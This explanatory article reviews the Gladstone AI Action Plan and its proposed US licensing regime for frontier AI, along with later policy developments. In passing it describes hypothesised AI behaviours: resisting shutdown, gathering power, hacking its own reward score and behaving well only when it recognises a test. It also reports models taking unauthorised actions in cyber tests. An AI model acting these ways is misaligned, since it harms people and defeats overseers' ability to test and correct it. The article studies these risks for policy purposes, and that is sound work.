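# The Gladstone AI Action Plan and its proposed US regulator for frontier AI

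## What the plan is and how its five parts fit together

The Gladstone AI Action Plan, or *Defense in Depth* (2024), is a set of proposals for preventing catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall wrote it for the US State Department through their consultancy, Gladstone AI. They propose emergency rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, then a federal agency with the power to license those systems, and eventually treaties that would hold other countries to similar limits. A disclaimer on the first page attributes these views to the authors alone, not to the State Department or the US government.

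### The commission

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, commissioned the plan. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the Harris brothers had been briefing officials about AI since 2021. Officials tended to agree that the risk was serious but said it was another department's responsibility. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Bureau invited bids for a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The U.S. State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, which appears to be that invitation, called for proposals on both intentional and accidental harm, and the finished plan keeps that distinction.

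Gladstone, a four-person company, won the $250,000 award. It delivered the plan on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The Department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided about monitoring AI.

Gladstone put a 13-page executive summary online and sent the full report to people who requested it. Much of what the public knows about the body of the report therefore comes from journalists and from readers such as Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and wrote a long commentary, *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). TIME gives the report's length as 247 pages, while Mowshowitz gives 284, or 161 without the references and acknowledgements.

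Beall, a former Defense Department official and one of the plan's three authors, had left Gladstone by the time it came out. On the day of publication, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political committee to raise money for passing AI safety laws. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat, in *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, that the committee was independent of Gladstone and that the firm had taken no outside funding.

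The Gladstone plan has a similar name to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House released in July 2025, but the two take nearly opposite positions on regulation. Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, describes the White House plan as a programme of deregulation and infrastructure investment in pursuit of "global AI dominance". Under that plan, federal agencies would also consider a state's AI regulations when awarding funding, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The two plans overlap somewhat on research. The summary of the White House plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments and biosecurity.

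### Two risks and a race

The Gladstone AI Action Plan covers only catastrophic risks, up to and including human extinction, and divides them into two kinds. One is *weaponization risk*, the risk that people use advanced AI to carry out catastrophic attacks, such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quotes an example from the plan, in which someone types an order to crash the North American electric grid and the system responds well enough to do it.

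*Loss of control* is the risk that an AI system becomes so capable that its developers can no longer contain or correct it. It is the less intuitive of the two risks, and *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a companion volume submitted in November 2023, sets out the argument for it. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour against a measurable objective. Most objectives have a dangerous shortcut when pursued with enough skill. For example, the surest way to maximise user engagement is to control the users. No one knows how to guarantee that the system internalises the objective its developers chose, either. A model trained to predict the next word might instead acquire the goal of lowering its recorded error score, and the best way to do that could be to hack the server that stores the score. A system cannot achieve its goal once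 it is switched off, and extra resources nearly always help. Resisting shutdown and gathering power are therefore useful steps toward almost any goal, even for a system without malice or consciousness.

This argument is theoretical, as the plan acknowledges. Krietzberg (2024), who reviewed the full text, quotes its concession in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and notes that the plan also finds no evidence that it would behave safely. The plan uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. The concession is somewhat dated now that real incidents have been reported, though these fall well short of the permanent loss of control that the plan is about. In September 2026, Fortune (2026)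 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, actions that caused real-world harm or could have.

The Action Plan argues that a race between *frontier AI labs* makes both risks worse. It defines these labs as organisations that build cutting-edge general-purpose AI and that aim at AGI or could plausibly reach it, and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. The first to reach AGI would probably collect most of the economic reward, so the labs have an immediate reason to build bigger systems and much less reason to spend on security or safety work that earns nothing. Weak security makes it easier for an attacker to steal a model and weaponize it, and too little safety research makes loss of control more likely.

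In the companion survey, Harris and colleagues explain why a lab would continue development despite its worries. Its competitors may not stop if it does, and each lab wants to be first so that its own safety measures are the ones in use. Nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a lab that plans to stop just short of danger could overshoot.

Jeremie Harris said in 2024 that many lab executives wanted a more balanced approach and that important people inside the labs would welcome government safeguards. Newer evidence is mixed. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Fortune. But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists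 to do the reverse. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. Lobbying against audits is hard to reconcile with Harris's account, since an audit law would bind a lab's competitors too.

### Compute, weights and breakout time

Most of the plan's controls act on computer chips or on the files that chips produce. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly by doing arithmetic on huge amounts of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros, for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the plan was written.

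Regulators care about training compute because it has tracked models' capabilities. According to the companion survey, the compute used to train leading models is growing more than fourfold a year, and larger models are consistently more capable than smaller ones. Training compute also depends on specialised chips, which are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers in a trained model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model without repeating the training. The Gladstone AI Action Plan estimates that adapting an acquired model for weaponization would cost hundreds of dollars.

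The authors combine these ideas in the *AI breakout timeline*, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. In its simplest form this is a division:

breakout time = training compute required ÷ operations per second that the actor's chips can sustain

An actor whose chips sustain 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about eight months, to match GPT-4. With half the chips, it would need sixteen months. If someone then published a training method that needed half the compute, the time would fall back to eight months without the actor acquiring any more chips. The Action Plan uses this breakout time to express trade-offs between policies, and its example licensing scheme aims for 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent. Breakout time covers only training from scratch. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to wait,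 so chip controls achieve little against theft unless the labs also protect their files.

### The five lines of effort

The plan groups its actions into five "lines of effort", or LOEs. The executive summary gives a branch of government and a number of years only for LOE1 and LOE4. The other entries below follow from the actions the summary lists.

| Line of effort | Aim | Who acts | Time span | Bodies created |
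|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOE1 | Stabilise AI development with interim safeguards and controls on the supply chain | Executive branch | 1–3 years | AI Observatory; AI Safety Task Force |
| LOE2 | Prepare government to detect and respond to AI incidents | Federal agencies jointly | None given | Interagency working groups |
| LOE3 | Fund safety research and develop technical standards | US government | None given | None named |
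| LOE4 | Put safeguards into law, with licensing and liability | Congress | 4 years and more | Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) |
| LOE5 | Extend safeguards abroad and secure the supply chain | US government with allies | Near-term diplomacy, then longer-term measures | International AI Agency (IAIA); AI Supply Chain Control Regime (ASCCR) |

LOE1, LOE4 and LOE5 are best understood as one set of rules in successive legal forms. Its core is the RADA ("responsible AI development and adoption") safeguards, which are safety and security duties for developers. These would begin as interim rules under the executive branch, because the authors fear that ordinary policymaking would be too slow to keep up with events. Congress would then write them into statute, and diplomats would carry them into international law. Mowshowitz noted that the interim safeguards are mostly the same system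 that the plan later has Congress enact.

For those rules to work, LOE2 would supply officials who understand the technology, and LOE3 would supply technical standards for them to apply. The closest link is from LOE2 to LOE4. Contingency planners would work out how much warning the government needs before another actor catches up with the state of the art. The new agency would then set its compute thresholds so that this catch-up time, the "breakout timeline", is at least that long. Harris and colleagues expect the thresholds to change with the planners' needs and the technology.

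The order matters because the interim rules give the government time to build capacity, with law following and treaties coming last. This order also makes the plan vulnerable if Congress does nothing, since the Action Plan says that interim regulation may not be enough. The three years it allots to interim regulation end in February 2027, counting from the plan's delivery.

"Defense in depth", the phrase in the title, means using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. If smugglers get chips past an export control, licensing and security rules should still keep them from obtaining a dangerous model. The Action Plan recommends this wide margin because the worst outcomes are severe and irreversible, and nobody knows how likely they are.

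Several of these layers share a weakness, though, which limits how much protection they add together. Export controls in LOE1, compute thresholds in LOE4 and the supply chain regime in LOE5 all assume that dangerous models need a great deal of compute, so better algorithms weaken all three at once. TIME quotes the authors' warning that containing AI through compute "could ultimately become impractical". Security for model weights and legal liability depend on that assumption less directly, if at all.

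### What the urgency rests on

The authors spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people. These included officials from the US, British and Canadian governments, large cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and staff at the frontier labs, some of whom they reached informally.

The authors quote lab staff without naming them or their employers. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one person described what the authors called a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected AGI soon but lacked the containment measures to stop one from escaping. The authors also wrote that technical staff at many labs privately thought their labs' defences could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker.

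Gladstone also asked staff at frontier labs to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report calls these estimates informal and probably biased. Edouard Harris later said they came from only "5-10" people, Krietzberg reported. The question was also vague, since, as Mowshowitz pointed out, an election result can have global and irreversible effects.

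Mowshowitz already believed most of what the report says about the labs, but he objected that it gives nobody else a reason to believe it. A sceptic can assume that the few people quoted were the most worried of the 200 interviewed, and that any project of this size would produce alarming quotations. He wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their own lab unprepared, and concluded that without them an informed sceptic had no need to change their mind.

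In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the team sought out every important group with informed views, including people sceptical of AI risk, and spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff at the top labs. It also visited academic researchers, AI auditing firms and civil society groups. It then held workshops where officials and experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US government "red-teamed" the work, attacking the analysis and recommendations to find weak points.

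This reasonably answers the charge that Gladstone only talked to people who agreed with it. It does not answer Mowshowitz's complaint about which remarks the report included and how common those views were. Officials can find bad recommendations by red-teaming them, but they can't learn what fraction of a lab's engineers are worried that way.

Better numbers on expert opinion come from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Fortune cites. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The letter of July 2026 shows that concern inside the labs now extends far beyond a few anonymous sources, although its signers are self-selected.

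Some of the 2024 criticism also looks less convincing now. David Bader, a data scientist who liked the five lines of effort, told Krietzberg that AGI was still "a long way off". In September 2026 Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. That is little evidence about whether people can control such systems, but it weakens the argument that there is plenty of time to find out.

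The staff's claims about security and containment are a different kind of evidence from their forecasts. An inspector with access could check whether a particular lab monitors its experimental systems or could stop a determined thief, but Gladstone had no power to inspect anyone.

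## The first steps: interim safeguards, government preparedness and safety research

A president could begin the first three lines of effort before Congress passes a regulatory law. Congress would still have to provide much of the money, and the mandatory parts of LOE1 depend on stretching statutes written for other purposes. Since 2024 the US government has set up offices and programmes that resemble several of Gladstone's proposals, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that officials took the ideas from this plan.

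### LOE1: an observatory, interim rules and a task force

The AI Observatory would give the government current, reliable information about advanced AI. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes it as a national centre for evaluating and analysing AI threats and sharing information. Mowshowitz says it would also study emergency preparedness. He thought nobody could object to it unless they wanted the government to be caught off guard. That seems right, but the Observatory would see only what the labs chose or were required to share. If its staff relied on published papers and product launches, they would learn about a dangerous model at the same time as everyone else.

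When Gladstone delivered its plan, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers to report to the government any training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the resulting weights, and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, ending the reporting requirement.

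The closest thing to an Observatory today is a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Harris and his co-authors had written that existing offices could take on some of the functions they proposed.

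*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the center's work. Staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security. They concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The center also studies foreign systems, such as GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

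The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has fairly wide access to American labs. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release.

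The office is short of money and stable leadership, though. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The office has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the office's senior officials will answer to the White House's science and cyber directors.

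Critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others expect it to bring more influence and money. The observatory Gladstone proposed would serve officials first, so the fact that the center is silent toward the public is not enough by itself to rule it out for that role. Its budget and turnover look like bigger problems. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, had urged the government in November 2025 to fund the center properly and make it the lead agency for AI risks.

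#### Making safeguards mandatory

Monitoring the labs would not by itself change what they do, so LOE1 also includes interim RADA safeguards, which the executive branch would make mandatory. They are modeled on responsible scaling policies, in which a lab commits to stronger safety and security measures as its systems become more capable. Anthropic published one in September 2023. Gladstone wanted to extend the approach to other companies across the AI supply chain.

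Mowshowitz thought the government could probably bring other labs up to the standard of Anthropic's policy, or OpenAI's similar framework, through cooperation, and compel holdouts such as Meta if necessary. He presumed that Gladstone wanted something much stricter.

A stricter regime needs legal authority. According to Mowshowitz, the plan lists four existing laws that might supply it, but concedes that they might not apply. One is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can put defence orders ahead of civilian ones, pay to expand the production of critical goods and demand information from industry. Biden's reporting rule relied on this Act. Requiring a lab to report a training run is a modest use of the power to demand information, but forbidding the run is much harder to justify under a law meant mainly to get things produced, and a lab that sued would have a reasonable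 case. According to CSET, the July 2025 White House plan uses the Act more traditionally, as one of several sources of investment in advanced manufacturing.

The repeal of the 2023 order exposed another weakness, which is that a new president can withdraw a predecessor's executive actions on taking office. Gladstone's interim phase was to last one to three years, so any safeguards adopted in 2024 would have had to survive a presidential election in their first year.

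The AI Safety Task Force would coordinate the agencies that apply and oversee the safeguards. It would also watch for signs of weaponization and loss of control, and prepare the handover to a permanent regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, has a similar name and much more senior members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that the vice president and treasury secretary belong to it. The White House links it to "continued U.S. leadership". A group of that rank could certainly get agencies to cooperate, but it has no equivalent of the RADA safeguards to enforce. (The fourth part of LOE1, controls on the supply chain, rests on firmer export law.)

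#### The voluntary fallback

If the executive branch lacked the authority to impose the interim safeguards, Gladstone proposed that the government ask labs to pause voluntarily at 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4, and ask cloud companies to cooperate. Mowshowitz responded "Good luck with that." He expected the cloud companies to refuse, and the major labs to do the same without much stronger evidence that a pause was needed. Both groups would be giving up revenue for a pause that, in his view, nobody had yet justified well enough.

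Events since then mostly support him. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026, but only after their own models had misbehaved, which is the kind of evidence he said was missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "pacing the frontier". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, his proposal includes placing independent evaluators inside labs and coordinating safety standards among developers and governments. That is much more than labs offered in 2024, but it isn't an agreement to stop at a fixed amount of compute.

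The government has meanwhile made voluntary cooperation its main policy. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president presented the September 2026 accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News found that by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing so. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, two months after an executive order on early government access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the text. Without it, outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping their commitments.

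### LOE2: recognising an emergency and knowing what to do

LOE2 is about the government's own competence. The Action Plan reports that understanding of advanced AI varied a lot between agencies, and proposes four remedies. Interagency working groups would lead each line of effort. Officials would receive education and training. Analysts would develop an *indications and warnings* framework, a term from military intelligence for a list of observable signs that a particular danger is approaching. Planners would then write contingency plans for specific scenarios.

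Mowshowitz had no objection in principle, but he found the lists of participants and training topics too long and poorly ranked, with more facts than busy officials could absorb. The plan recommends heavy spending on educating officials, and Gladstone stood to gain from this because, as TIME notes, it runs technical briefings on AI for government employees. The firm may well have been right about the need, having seen the gaps at first hand.

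An invented example shows how the parts of LOE2 would fit together. Suppose a lab's monitoring system detects a very large file transfer from a server that holds the weights of an unreleased model. The transfer could be theft, or it could have a harmless cause such as a faulty backup. If harmless causes trigger 50 of these alarms a year and real theft triggers one, any single alarm has a 1 in 51 chance of being real, or about 2%. Under the framework, the lab might therefore only need to investigate at once and notify a government contact.

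Now suppose the lab finds that someone used an employee's password from an unfamiliar location that same night. Say this second sign accompanies 80% of thefts and 4% of false alarms. In an average year the two signs would then occur together in 0.8 thefts and 2 false alarms, so the chance of a real theft becomes

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 2) ≈ 29%

That is high enough to start the contingency plan for stolen weights. The lab cuts off access to the server and preserves its logs. The FBI opens an investigation, and cloud companies check for new customers running a model of that size. Government evaluators who tested the model earlier tell the other agencies what it can do. Power grid operators get a warning if the model is good at finding software flaws, and health agencies get one if it is strong in biology.

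The plan has to work within hours because anyone who steals the model's weights can skip training. Planners would have far longer to respond to a rival building an equivalent model from scratch, which is the case the 18-month breakout target addresses.

Theft is easier to plan for than loss of control, because security staff already know what it looks like. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Researchers have some candidates, including deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself, but they haven't agreed how much of any of these should trigger a response. Mowshowitz thinks nearly everyone in national security needs a concrete scenario, and that many can imagine only one with a human enemy. Scenario-based planning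 suits these people, but it could leave the government better prepared for weaponization than for loss of control.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed response plans for a longer list of scenarios: the theft of weights, the discovery of unacceptable risks, a rival's development of AGI, threats of military action and attempts by insiders to seize power. It also recommends separating the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it. This separation would make sense for the Observatory too, since managers have a reason to want low estimates.

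The July 2025 White House plan includes some of LOE2. According to *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the White House plan would strengthen the federal response to AI incidents through planning and sharing information about vulnerabilities. IAPS researchers cautioned that success would depend on agencies with shrinking resources. CNAS reviewed US preparedness that November and found persistent gaps. It recommended better information sharing from developers to government and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both would matter in the example above, where nothing happens until someone at the lab tells the government.

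By the summer of 2026 there were real incidents to learn from. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a writer who had worked in counterterrorism and cyberdefence, argued that the signs of danger are often visible but officials lack a way to assemble them into a picture that prompts action. An indications and warnings framework is meant to provide this.

### LOE3: research and the limits of testing

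A contingency plan is of limited use if nobody knows how to make the system safe again. LOE3 would fund research on safety and security, including alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Harris and colleagues ask for "AGI-scalable" alignment research, whose methods should keep working on systems far more capable than today's.

The plan sorts this research by the access it needs:

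- Some work needs only models whose weights are already public, and researchers can share the results with everyone. Edouard Harris gave VentureBeat an example of an open problem here, which is how to find out how dangerous someone could make a public model by training it further.
- Other work needs the labs' proprietary models. The government could negotiate and pay for access, and build secure facilities in which outside researchers could use the models without putting the weights at risk.
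- National security work needs unrestricted access to frontier models in a classified setting, and researchers could not publish much of what they found.

Mowshowitz agreed with this division but doubted the government could carry it out. He thought funding might arrive too late or go to poorly chosen projects, and so do little good or even some harm, but he still considered it worth trying.

LOE3 would also produce technical standards, which the government would review regularly as the field changed. Regulators would need these standards to turn a phrase like "adequate security" into something an inspector could check. Many would rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. The Gladstone AI Action Plan acknowledges that such tests can establish little.

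The most basic problem is that an evaluation can't prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails to design a pathogen, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may succeed once someone gives it better tools or further training. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Evaluators also can't predict which new abilities will appear in the next model.

Developers can undermine tests as well. A lab under pressure to release a product could train its model on questions like those in the evaluation, or run only the tests it expects to pass. Mowshowitz suggests giving the testing to a separate team and keeping the changing details of the tests from the people who build the model. In September 2026, safety claims still depended entirely on evaluations that companies ran themselves or bought from vendors they chose, according to the Federation of American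 Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The paper proposes a new body to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

The plan's third warning is that a sufficiently capable model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Mowshowitz thought signs of this had already appeared in Anthropic's Claude Opus model and in the company's research on "sleeper agents" (models trained to hide a harmful behaviour until they encounter a particular cue). This did not surprise him, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people who realise they are being tested and do whatever it takes to pass.

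Even a good test result is hard to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. If a new model attacks other computers less often in a simulation than its predecessor did, but also remarks more often that it is being tested, it may have better values or it may be better at noticing evaluations. Researchers can't tell which from the attack rate.

The US government is now doing some of the work in LOE3. AGORA lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the research priorities of the July 2025 White House plan. Interpretability could eventually help with test recognition, because researchers would not have to rely only on observing a model's behaviour. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Developers will find it harder to train for questions they have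 never seen. Secret questions are less useful when a model can recognise a test from its setting, and they don't determine what the government should do when a model performs badly. Under the voluntary agreements, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

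## Licensing frontier AI: the proposed agency and its tiers

Under LOE4, Congress would create the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), an agency with the power to write binding rules and issue licences. According to TIME, a company at the frontier would need government permission both to train a model above a certain amount of compute and to deploy it. Training above a higher compute threshold would be illegal.

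A company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, can estimate that figure from how many chips it will use and for how long, so it knows before it starts whether it needs a licence. To get one, it would have to meet the RADA safeguards. After training, it would test the model and apply for permission to release it. A regulator that looked only at released models would miss the earlier period, when a thief could steal the weights from the lab or the lab could lose control of a model during testing.

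FAISA could also raise a threshold once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models showed dangerous capabilities. Raising a threshold could be difficult, because Gladstone itself warns that tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the agency would have little other evidence. Lowering one would do nothing about models whose weights were already on the internet.

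### The example tiers

The plan illustrates the scheme with four tiers. Mowshowitz reported the boundaries below and suggested higher ones.

| Tier | Example boundary | Main consequence | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | Developers can presumably publish weights | Below 10²⁴ |
| 2 | From 10²³ FLOP | Developers must check the model's MMLU score | From 10²⁴ |
| 3 | From 10²⁴ FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Developers need approval and must protect the weights | From 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
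| 4 | From 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody may build the model for now | From 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Using it as a second route into Tier 3 would catch a model that was unusually capable for its compute. But only Tier 2 developers would have to run the test, so it would miss a very efficient model below 10²³ FLOP. The 70% threshold is also outdated. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 70%, and models small enough to run on a laptop have since scored higher.

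The main duties begin at Tier 3. The developer would have to meet safety and security requirements for training, monitoring and deploying the model, and keep others from stealing the weights. Gladstone describes a leak at this level as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". It considers the risk of losing control of Tier 4 models too high for anyone to build them yet.

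Mowshowitz thought the duties were mostly reasonable and that any sane system would have tiers like these, but he objected to the numerical thresholds. GPT-3.5 falls a little under halfway up Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale, and he didn't think publishing its weights would matter much, especially a year later. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra fall in Tier 4. He saw no political path to banning the kind of models people already used every day, and not enough evidence to justify it.

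Edouard Harris replied in a comment under the post that the numbers were all examples, not recommendations. He said they showed how a regulator could calculate mutually consistent thresholds, and that the field was moving too fast for any specific figure to last. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people will treat an example as a proposal anyway, so it is best to choose numbers you would actually use. That seems fair. Harris's correction establishes that Gladstone recommended a flexible system, not a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a legislator still can't learn from it how strict Gladstone thinks the system should be.

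The published accounts also differ on where the example ban would start. TIME describes a ceiling just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, which would have left both models legal. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is twice the Tier 4 line he gives and would put the model above it. TIME might have been describing the 10²⁶ FLOP in the plan's proposal for a voluntary pause, which is above GPT-4. Harris's comment counts against this explanation, because he cites TIME's sentence as a correct description of the Tier 3 threshold.

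More likely, both accounts describe the top of Tier 3, and Gladstone used a lower or more heavily rounded figure for GPT-4's training compute, though this is a guess. OpenAI has never published the actual figure, and both GPT-4 and the ceiling round to 10²⁵ at the nearest power of ten. If the 2.1 × 10²⁵ estimate is right and the limit is exactly 10²⁵, the proposal would have made it illegal to train GPT-4 again, whatever Gladstone intended.

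### What an 18-month breakout time allows

Harris and colleagues meant the 18-month target for a GPT-4 equivalent to hold even under worst-case assumptions. A rough calculation, which is not the plan's own, shows how little hardware that allows. Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds, so the actor's chips could sustain no more than

2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

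Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) per second. Training runs fall well short of that peak. At 40% of peak, each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the limit equals about 1,100 chips.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, the same 1,100 chips would finish in six months. To restore the 18 months, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 370 chips, or about 250 if the actor could run them at 60% of their peak. "Worst-case assumptions" would have to include such improvements, so the true limit would start below 1,100.

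A cluster with the computing power of a million H100s, roughly the scale of the largest in 2026, could do the same job in about 15 hours. A breakout target therefore doesn't constrain the companies that own such clusters. The government would have to rely on licences and inspections to control what those companies train, and use the chip cap to slow down everyone else.

The regulator would also have to decide what level of capability the 18 months is measured against. Gladstone defines breakout time by the current state of the art, so its cap would loosen as the labs advance. If the best models took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, an actor could own about 53,000 H100s and still need 18 months to match them, but that actor could build a GPT-4 equivalent in under two weeks. If the worry is that a particular capability lets someone build a biological weapon, the regulator would need a cap tied to that fixed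 level of danger, which would tighten as algorithms improve.

### Open weights and published research

The plan's most contentious proposals concern what people may publish. TIME reports that the plan urges the authorities to consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. Edouard Harris called this an "extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said the team had looked hard for alternatives. The team made the recommendation because anyone with the weights can cheaply strip out a model's safety training. A company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

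That argument holds at any threshold, but the drawbacks of a ban depend heavily on where the threshold is. Under the example tiers, developers clearly could not publish Tier 3 weights, and Mowshowitz thought the open question was where to draw the line within Tier 2. Ben Brooks, another critic who read the full plan, had also commented on the example limits. Harris said his correction applied to most of what Brooks wrote.

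In July 2024, five months after Gladstone delivered the plan, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it said took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The plan's example tiers would have barred anyone from building that model, let alone releasing it. No known catastrophe followed, which supports Mowshowitz's view of the specific thresholds. It is weaker evidence about the principle behind them, since stronger open models could still turn out to be dangerous.

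Gregory Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that he understood why open models worry policymakers. But US law has limited reach, and he asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe. In 2026 the harder case is China, where companies such as Z.ai publish the weights of their models. A US ban would stop American companies from releasing more open models, but Americans could still download those already published. A ban would do more good if the most capable open models were American, because it would then at least delay the spread of the newest capabilities.

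FAISA could also explore blocking the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient. The reason is the arithmetic above, in which one threefold improvement cut the chip cap from 1,100 to 370. According to Mowshowitz, the plan notes that such work often comes from outside the major labs. Its examples include FlashAttention, which performs a central step in these models while moving less data in the chip's memory, and direct preference optimization, a simpler method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers published both openly, and much of the field now uses them.

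Mowshowitz could see why Gladstone wanted this but thought it went too far, and the plan concedes that such controls could harm the US industry and prove unworkable. They would also invite lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the litigation risks of AI legislation, examines both approval rules for releasing models and a scheme for classifying AI research. It identifies risks under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully. The publication controls look more open to legal challenge than the licensing rules, because a ban on publishing a mathematical method restricts speech directly, while a licence to run 10,000 chips for three months is easier to defend as a rule about conduct.

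### Competition, capture and decay

The Gladstone AI Action Plan accepts that licensing would slow American companies down. In Mowshowitz's summary of its defence, most AI businesses would never come near the thresholds, and the labs that did would lose only the speed they gain by leaving the public to bear the risks. Better security would also stop foreign competitors from copying American models. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but thought the plan's example thresholds, taken literally, would gravely harm US competitiveness and drive development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He expected his own thresholds to have very little effect, except on future models that might be dangerous.

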